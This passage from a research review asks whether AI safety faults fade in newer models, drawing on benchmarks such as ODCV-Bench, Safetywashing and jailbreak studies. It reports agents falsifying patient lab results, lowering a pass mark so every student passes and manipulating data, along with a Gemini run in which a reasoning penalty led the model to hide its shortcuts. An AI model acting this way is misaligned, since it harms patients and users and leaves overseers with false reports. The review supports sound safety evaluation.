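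If each comparison were a separate coin toss, 26 or more heads in 30 would occur about three times in 100,000. But the comparisons involve only four pairs of models, and several of the traits are similar. If all the traits within a pair tended to improve or worsen together, the result would be closer to four heads in four tosses, which happens one time in 16. Some improvements were also small. For example, Claude's score for false balance went from 1.45 to 1.40 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5.

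Tests that ask a model to choose an option also differ from tests that ask it to write an answer. In Keough's test of flattery, which used written replies, Gemini 2.5 models were more sycophantic than Gemini 2.0 models, while Bosnjakovic found Gemini 2.5 Flash better than its predecessor on every trait. The tests included different Gemini models, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they show how much a claim of progress can depend on the test.

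### Agents under pressure to meet a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, which puts an agent in 40 simulated jobs where breaking a rule is the only or easiest way to reach a target. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have a laboratory result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10. An agent running MiniMax-M2.7 decided, without evidence, that these results "might be data entry errors" and overwrote all 25.

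Each job has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only mentions why the target matters. Four models grade the agent's actions, but no model grades its own. Li and colleagues tested 12 recent models and the predecessors of nine of them. The share of runs with a deliberate violation fell in five of the nine families and rose in four, which is about the split expected by chance.

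| Models | Older model | Newer model | Larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | No |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | No |

Gemini's violations became reliably less severe, but the fall in their number could be chance. It still broke rules about twice as often as GPT-5.5, which had got worse. Claude's record of no violations is impressive, but with only 40 scenarios, its true failure rate could be almost 9%.

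This result looks less favourable than Bosnjakovic's, but most of the nine pairs are point releases, where Bosnjakovic found no pattern either. Only the Chinese family GLM moved to a new major version, from 4.6 to 5.1, and its severity fell the most. One family is too few to establish a rule. The tests also measure different things, so a model that picks the honest option in a short passage may still falsify records when its task depends on doing so.

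### Which problems shrink as models become more capable?

A company can make a model larger and train it on more text without doing extra safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined which safety scores tend to be higher in more capable models anyway. The title means presenting a general gain in capability as progress on safety.

They first gave each model a single capability score. They took its results on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and converted each result into *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the average model. Then they added the results together with weights:

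capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Principal component analysis set the weights *w* so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible. For chat models, this single score captured about 71% of the variation, because a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at the other subjects too.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. With *m* models and no ties, the measure, called Spearman's correlation, is

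ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*m* × (*m*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A value of 1 means that more capable models are always safer, and −1 that they are always less safe.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
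|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Fair decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are missing (BBQ) | −0.37 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
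| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues treat correlations between −0.4 and 0.4 as low. By that standard, capability had a low correlation with the results on bias and on this type of jailbreak. More capable models were better at recognising misconceptions and ethical rules, but they were also more sycophantic and had more knowledge of weapons.

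Small changes to a test can change what it measures. When a BBQ question includes the fact needed to answer it, the correlation rises from −0.37 to 0.77, because the question then mostly tests reading. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for using this version to measure safety.

The two ethics results differ because one test measures what a model knows and the other measures what it does. ODCV-Bench shows the same gap between knowledge and behavior in newer models. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 17 runs, and when Li and colleagues later asked it to grade those runs, it called 14 of them unethical.

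The correlations don't prove that scale alone caused the improvements. The study compared 26 chat models from 2024 or earlier with each other, not older and newer versions of the same model, and a company that can afford a large model can also afford more post-training. Later work by AISI, with other models and attacks, also found that scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained little of how well a model resisted jailbreaks. Later evidence for the finding on sycophancy is weaker. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend since 2024, and Bosnjakovic found less sycophancy in newer generations, perhaps because developers now train against it.

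Capability therefore explains only some of the pattern. Four other explanations can all be partly true: developers fix the faults they can see, training itself produces some harms, some harms require skill, and attackers and users adapt.

### Developers fix what they can see

If this explanation is right, a fault should fade once it is embarrassing, easy to notice and covered by a well-known test, while less visible forms of it should remain. Bias fits this pattern well, since models stopped favouring White-coded names in the hiring audit but some later models still rated African American English as less articulate. Cheating on tasks may be another example, now that developers test for it. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

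Attention and testing don't fully explain which risks fade. Hallucination persists even though it is perhaps the best-known fault of chatbots and has many tests of its own. Attention isn't enough when guessing also raises scores on the usual tests. Gemma 3's results on cybercrime got worse, although cybercrime is an obvious risk to test for.

Developers can also remove the visible sign of a fault without fixing the fault. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run with a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways of getting the reward without properly doing the task, such as making a program pass its tests without making it work. Google accidentally applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning.

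*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and left 11 of them out of its reasoning. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, it took 126 at the end and left out about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen the number of shortcuts fall from 89 to about 80, although the number left out had roughly quadrupled.

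In a similar run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, so the penalty probably caused it to stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any product. It shows that a penalty can have this effect, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

### How far alignment training carries over

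Even when a developer trains away the behaviour itself, the improvement may not extend to situations the training left out. In May 2026 Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas raised its score on that test but did not improve its results in separate audits.

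Less direct training worked better. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the fictional test to about zero. In the training examples, somebody else had to make the choice, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped.

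Some risks may fade while others stay because a model can pass a narrow set of examples by learning a narrow rule. Suppose a developer shows a model a hundred cases in which it must not delete a company's files. The model could learn to respect other people's property, or only to leave files alone. Both rules fit every example, and the difference appears only in a new kind of case, such as when the model has to decide whether to change a patient's laboratory result.

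These experiments don't establish how well the method works in general. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to a similar one. In two ODCV-Bench scenarios, an agent checks whether experimental results reach a statistical threshold and then writes a report. When the report was for a journal, the models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs, mostly by manipulating the data. When it was for the renewal of a government research grant, they did so in 4.5%. The files and instructions also differ somewhat between the two scenarios, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who had tested only the grant scenario would have thought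 the models were honest with data.

If safety training often works this narrowly, developers who fix the faults they can see will improve a model's test scores faster than its behaviour elsewhere. Risks should then fade first in short conversations, where developers have the most examples, and last in long, unusual tasks.

### Training itself produces some harms

Some faults, such as sycophancy and guessing, may result from what training rewards. If so, they should appear in models from every company that trains this way and last until somebody changes the reward. Sycophancy nearly fits this pattern, since Conlon and Schwardmann found it in every model they tested.

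The explanation is much worse at predicting how serious a fault will be. Companies use broadly similar methods, but in ODCV-Bench their models broke the rules in 0% to 62.8% of runs. Bosnjakovic ranked five developers on 14 faults, and Anthropic came first or second on 13 of them while Meta came last on 10. Meta's position is largely due to one small, older Llama model, without which the company would have risen from fifth to third on some faults. Even so, the ranking was too consistent to be an accident, so companies must have some control over these faults. In Keough's experiment, one short instruction cut flattery sharply, which also suggests that some sycophancy persists because companies haven't chosen to remove it.

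The stage of training matters too. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks for rewards, seems to matter less. The researchers expected the opposite and warn that the result may not apply to other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

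If it applies more widely, it would help explain why Bosnjakovic found a pattern between generations but none between point releases. A company that pretrains a new model and writes new example answers has to rebuild much of the model's safety. The new model can be safer than the old one, as in most of Bosnjakovic's comparisons, or less safe, as with Gemma 3. A point release that only adds more practice on tasks would change less. This doesn't explain GPT-5.5, which broke rules far more often than GPT-5.1 although both belong to the same generation.

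### Some harms require skill

A model needs some knowledge of biology to help design a biological weapon, and it needs to be good at inference to work out who wrote an anonymous post. These risks should grow as models improve, unless safeguards improve too. *Safetywashing* reports strong negative correlations between models' general capabilities and their safety scores on weapons knowledge, which fits this prediction. However, the correlations are partly true by definition, because the test counts knowing the right answer as unsafe.

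Skill can also make an agent better at breaking rules. Li and colleagues compared two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. In one scenario, the agent had to grade students under a fixed policy, and at least 85% were supposed to pass. The smaller model ran the grading program, got a pass rate of 71% and stopped. The larger one read the program's code, found that it could change the pass mark, and lowered it until every student passed. Across all 80 runs, only the larger model broke the rules in ten, and only the smaller one did in four.

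In another family, the reverse was true, and the larger model broke the rules less often. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview is much larger than Qwen3.6-27B. Only the smaller model broke the rules in 13 runs, and only the larger one did in one run. In one scenario, a patient had severe abdominal pain and a fever, and the agent was supposed to keep the cost of tests to $500. The smaller model ordered $450 of laboratory tests and left out a scan. The larger one ordered the scan because the patient might need urgent surgery, even though it went over the limit.

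Both larger models interpreted their situation more accurately, but one used this ability to get around the rule and the other used it to identify why the rule mattered. Capability alone is therefore a more reliable predictor of what a model could do than of how it will behave. Greater capability also reduces harms caused by missing knowledge, such as errors about drug interactions.

### Attackers and users adapt

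A safeguard that stops current attacks may fail against later ones. If attackers adapt, a new model should resist old attacks better than attacks designed for it. In Mitra's tests, attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, while attacks developed against Gemma 4 itself succeeded 12.3% of the time. Testing Gemma 4 with only the old attacks would have underestimated the success rate of the new ones about fivefold.

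Most of the attacks probably relied on quirks of one particular model, since they rarely carried over in either direction between generations. Those developed against later generations succeeded against Gemma 1 less than 8% of the time, and Google can't have prepared Gemma 1 for attacks that didn't exist yet. The failure of old attacks on newer models therefore doesn't show that Google had fixed the weaknesses they used. Real attackers can also get around poor carryover by sharing attacks that work on many models.

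Users who mean no harm also adapt by giving a more capable model longer tasks and checking its answers less. The model can then make fewer mistakes per task, but each one can do more damage. NewsGuard's audits involve another kind of change, since new false stories appear every month whether or not chatbots improve.

Adaptation by attackers and users explains least about faults that need neither an adversary nor a change in use, such as rating a dialect as less articulate or inventing a councillor's birthday. Attackers also do not always keep up with new models. AISI's experts needed far longer to break the safeguards against biological misuse in the newer of two systems.

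Comparing finished models can't fully separate these explanations, because a company usually changes the size, the training text and the post-training together. Tracking a behaviour during training would be a better test. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to do this for reinforcement learning by measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. A developer could use such measurements to check, for example, whether rewarding an agent for meeting its targets also teaches it to falsify records. Outsiders would need the company's cooperation, since they can't observe the training of a commercial model.
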